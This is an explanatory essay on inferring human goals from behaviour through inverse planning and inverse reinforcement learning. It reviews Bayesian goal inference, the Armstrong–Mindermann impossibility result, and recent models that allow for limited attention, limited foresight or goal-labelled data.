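Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s to someone who plans fully, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing by the total for all available actions makes the probabilities add up to 1. As before, a higher β means more consistent choices. If two options are worth 30 and 10, the person chooses the better one 50% of the time when β = 0, 88% when β = 0.1 and 98% when β = 0.2.

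Economists interpret the randomness differently. In their models, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person always chooses the best option but knows things that the observer doesn't. Both interpretations lead to the same formula, in which a worse option is never more likely than a better one.

To infer a goal, the observer combines this formula with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) · P(goal)

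### A misread choice

Suppose one route starts with a loss of 70 and then yields a prize worth 100 to the person, while another route yields 10. A full planner takes the first route because it nets 30. A person who stops searching a route at a large loss, as many of Huys and colleagues' volunteers seemed to do, sees only the −70 and takes the 10.

An observer who assumes full planning infers that the prize's value minus 70 is at most 10, and therefore that the prize is worth at most 80.

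Allowing for noise does not solve the problem. Suppose the observer initially thinks the prize is equally likely to be worth 60 or 100, and uses β = 0.1. Someone who values it at 60 would take the 10 with probability 0.88, and someone who values it at 100 would do so with probability 0.12. After seeing the person take the 10 once, the observer gives the true value of 100 a probability of 12%. This falls to 1.8% after two such choices and about 0.25% after three. More evidence makes the observer more confident of the wrong answer, because the formula treats mistakes as random and this person makes the same mistake every time.

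The error matters if the observer acts on the person's behalf. For example, the observer would decline to buy the prize at a price of 85, even though buying it would leave the person 15 better off.

A different choice could show the observer that the assumption of full planning is false, though not what to replace it with. Suppose the first route now involves a loss of only 20 and the alternative yields 70. A loss of 20 doesn't stop the person's search, so the person sees that the first route is worth 80 and takes it. A full planner would do this only if the prize were worth at least 90, which contradicts the earlier limit of 80.

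### Do people judge each other's goals this way?

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people themselves infer goals by assuming that others plan efficiently. Sixteen participants watched a dot, representing an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze towards one of three marked places. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal.

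The inverse-planning model that allowed the alien's goal to change correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.82 for a model with a single fixed goal. The fixed-goal model could account for detours only as noise, so it fitted best with a low β of 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the changing-goal model. In a second experiment, 16 people saw the whole path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. The correlations were 0.95 for the changing-goal model and 0.57 for the fixed-goal model.

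A much simpler rule, that the goal is probably whatever the alien has just moved towards, did nearly as well, reaching 0.96 and 0.91, so these figures support inverse planning less strongly than they seem to. Better evidence comes from a few trials on which the alien went around a wall instead of through a gap in it. Its latest moves fitted places A and B equally well, but the gap would have been a shortcut to B. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, whereas under the simple rule the two were about equally likely.

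People don't seem to expect perfect planning, however. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes through a maze. They recruited 100 people and excluded five. Participants first solved puzzles, then judged which of two positions another player was trying to push a box to. Some of the positions were impossible to reach.

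Before seeing any moves, people tended to favour the easier goal. A formula predicted this preference well (a correlation of 0.91 across 20 maps). It defines a goal's difficulty as 5 plus the number of steps in its shortest solution, and makes each goal's probability proportional to the other goal's difficulty. If the shortest solutions take 10 and 25 steps, the difficulties are 15 and 30, so the easier goal has a probability of 30/45, or two-thirds.

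When the player then moved towards an impossible goal, participants' average confidence in the possible one fell from 0.56 to 0.24. A perfect planner would never set out for a goal it cannot reach, but the participants had reason to think a person might, because they themselves had taken about 15 steps on average before recognising that a puzzle was impossible.

A model in which the player looked only a limited distance ahead matched people's judgements far better than one in which the player made a complete plan at the start. Part of this advantage comes from the design, since two of the three types of map made a perfect planner's moves uninformative about its goal. The researchers in both studies also chose the movements that participants saw, so the results show what people assume about others but not how often they infer others' goals correctly.

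### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal a goal

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that the difficulty in the route example is general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state and has to work out R.

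Even this observer cannot rule out any reward function. For every R, there is a planner that produces the observed policy, namely one that ignores R and always outputs π. Less extreme planners also leave the goal open, as the route example shows:

| How the person chooses between the two routes | What taking the 10 implies about the prize |
|---|---|
| Plans fully | It is worth at most 80 |
| Stops after a large loss | Nothing |
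| Always takes the second route | Nothing |
| Tries to do as badly as possible | It is worth at least 80 |

The last two planners seem absurd, and a natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Any pair that fits the behaviour has to produce π, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π itself. Three absurd pairs need hardly anything more:

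- The planner always follows π, and every reward is 0.
- The planner takes the action with the largest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the smallest immediate reward. The reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

A realistic account of a person also has to specify which biases the person has and how strong they are, so it is probably longer than any of these. We cannot even tell whether the person wants the prize or wants to avoid it by choosing the simplest account. If every reward changes sign and the planner changes it back before planning, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer.

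Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the absurd pairs are close to the simplest possible, provided the programming language is reasonable. They argued, but did not prove, that the realistic pair is more complex. If much of human planning had a compact description, such as making the best use of limited computation, the realistic pair might be simpler than they expect. They considered this approach but thought it would be extremely difficult to carry out. It would also leave the problem of reversed signs unsolved.

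The proof implies that an observer needs some assumption about planning or goals that observation alone can't supply, but it doesn't imply that inferring goals is hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*. People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person went wrong, so they must share assumptions of this kind. Asking people what they were thinking still requires such an assumption, because their answers are also behaviour. The observer has to assume that people answer honestly and know their own reasons, but that is more plausible than assuming that they plan perfectly.

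Even a slightly wrong assumption about how people plan can lead to large errors in the goals inferred from their behaviour. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, cite a 2023 proof that in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, an arbitrarily small error in the model of behaviour can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred rewards. This is a worst-case result, so typical errors may be much smaller.

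### Building in a known bias

One reply is to replace the perfect planner with one that has a bias psychologists have found. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to attention. Its simulated driver plans with a construal, a simplified representation that leaves out some of the objects on the road. The driver usually includes whatever is most useful for planning, but may also habitually notice or ignore certain things, such as ice.

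In a small grid world, reaching the destination earned 100 points, hitting a traffic cone lost 10, and hitting a parked car lost 100 and ended the drive. Ice carried no penalty, but it made the car slip sideways 40% of the time. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and tried to recover those habits from 125 drives each. They estimated the habits for ice and cones well, but the habit for parked cars less accurately. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so severe that drivers tend to take account of parked cars whatever their habit.

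They then gave a standard inverse reinforcement learning method 100 drives by a driver who tended to ignore ice. The method already had the true rewards. It could add a bonus for driving on ice, as if the driver liked it, and adjust the noise and the discount rate. Even so, its best imitation of the driver was more erratic and sometimes failed to reach the destination. The original driver had crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the imitation crossed the first and largely avoided the second. No combination of these adjustments could reproduce the effect of not noticing the ice.

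Banerjee and colleagues also recovered the habits of simulated drivers in traffic scenes taken from real roads, using about 12 minutes of driving per driver. But they have not yet tested the method on human drivers, and it requires the observer to know the rewards. The observer therefore infers a bias from a known goal, whereas the observer in the route example knows neither the goal nor the bias.

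### Allowing for limited search

A second reply is to keep the reward function but assume that people plan only a limited number of steps ahead. A 2024 project had already tried this on 110 million Google Maps trips, in what Rawat and Rust describe as the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. The inferred preferences improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. A planner that looked ten steps ahead predicted people's routes at least as well as one with no limit.

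That project used the same limit for everyone. Kim, Jeong and colleagues let the limit vary with the situation in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026). They studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their model contains several planners that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps, from 2 to 10 for the crossing and 12 to 24 for the highway. Each planner uses a learned value for rewards after its last step, as in plan-until-habit. Another part of the model sets how much weight each planner gets in each state.

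The table shows how often the person took the action that each method gave the highest probability, in episodes the researchers held back from the fitting.

| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 55% | 63% |
| One fixed depth | 61% | 65% |
| Depth varies with the situation | 65% | 72% |
| Imitation without any reward function | 69% | 79% |

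Limiting the search improved the predictions, and letting the limit vary improved them further. However, a method that copied people's actions predicted more accurately than any of these, so predictive accuracy alone does not justify inferring rewards.

Changing the assumption about planning changed the inferred goals little more than running the same method again did. The rewards inferred by the new method and the standard one correlated at 0.75 for the crossing and 0.86 for the highway, while those from two runs of the new method correlated at about 0.80 and 0.87. This may mean that the standard method's inferences about these people were not badly wrong, or that both methods were wrong in the same way. We can't tell which from this study, because it had no independent record of what the participants wanted.

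The inferred planning depth is also uncertain. On the highway, the estimated change in a person's depth near another car varied a lot from one run to the next. Kim and colleagues suggest testing the measure by putting people under time pressure, which should reduce how far they look ahead.

### Learning how people behave from data

A third reply is to learn the connection between goals and actions from examples, with few assumptions about planning. Early work on choices between gambles showed that this approach takes a lot of data. Ho and Griffiths (2021) report in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that psychological models generally beat standard machine learning in a 2015 competition with 90 pairs of gambles for training. With over 10,000 pairs, a neural network beat every existing theory. A model that combined the classic theories did equally well with much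 less data.

Such a network predicts which gamble a person will take, but not which would serve them better. To learn about goals, researchers need examples of behaviour whose goals are known. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) learns a separate policy for each possible goal from such examples, then checks which policy best matches a new sequence of actions.

They illustrate the idea with someone who can walk to a grocery store in the northeast or to work in the southeast. Walking east is an efficient start to either trip, so an observer who assumes only that people take efficient routes can't tell which trip it is. But this person likes to reach the store through a park to the north. Suppose earlier walks show that the person starts 10% of trips to the store and 50% of trips to work by going east. If the two trips are equally common, the probability that someone walking east is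 going to work is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%.

In a small grid world with preferences of this kind, Elhadad and colleagues' method recognised goals almost perfectly, while a method that assumed efficient behaviour scored 0.3 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers constructed the paths, and a real person's habits may be less regular. Their method also chooses from a fixed list of goals, so it can't recognise a goal for which it has no examples.

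Schwarzer and colleagues infer rewards directly from behaviour. They train a neural network on many tasks for which they know both the behaviour and the rewards, so that it can estimate the rewards in a new task. They prove that with enough data this approach makes the best possible use of the behaviour, even if the behaviour is far from optimal. The proof holds only if people behave in the new tasks as they did in the training examples. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines a related problem for AI systems. Their actions only partly reveal their model of the world, so an observer may be unable to tell which of several actions a system will take when the environment changes.

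The known rewards in the training examples also have to be the ones people were pursuing. In Fakhari and colleagues' grid experiment, a researcher would probably use the points participants earned as these rewards. If someone gave up a few points to avoid a long route, a network trained on the points would treat this choice as a planning mistake and learn to correct for it when inferring other people's goals.
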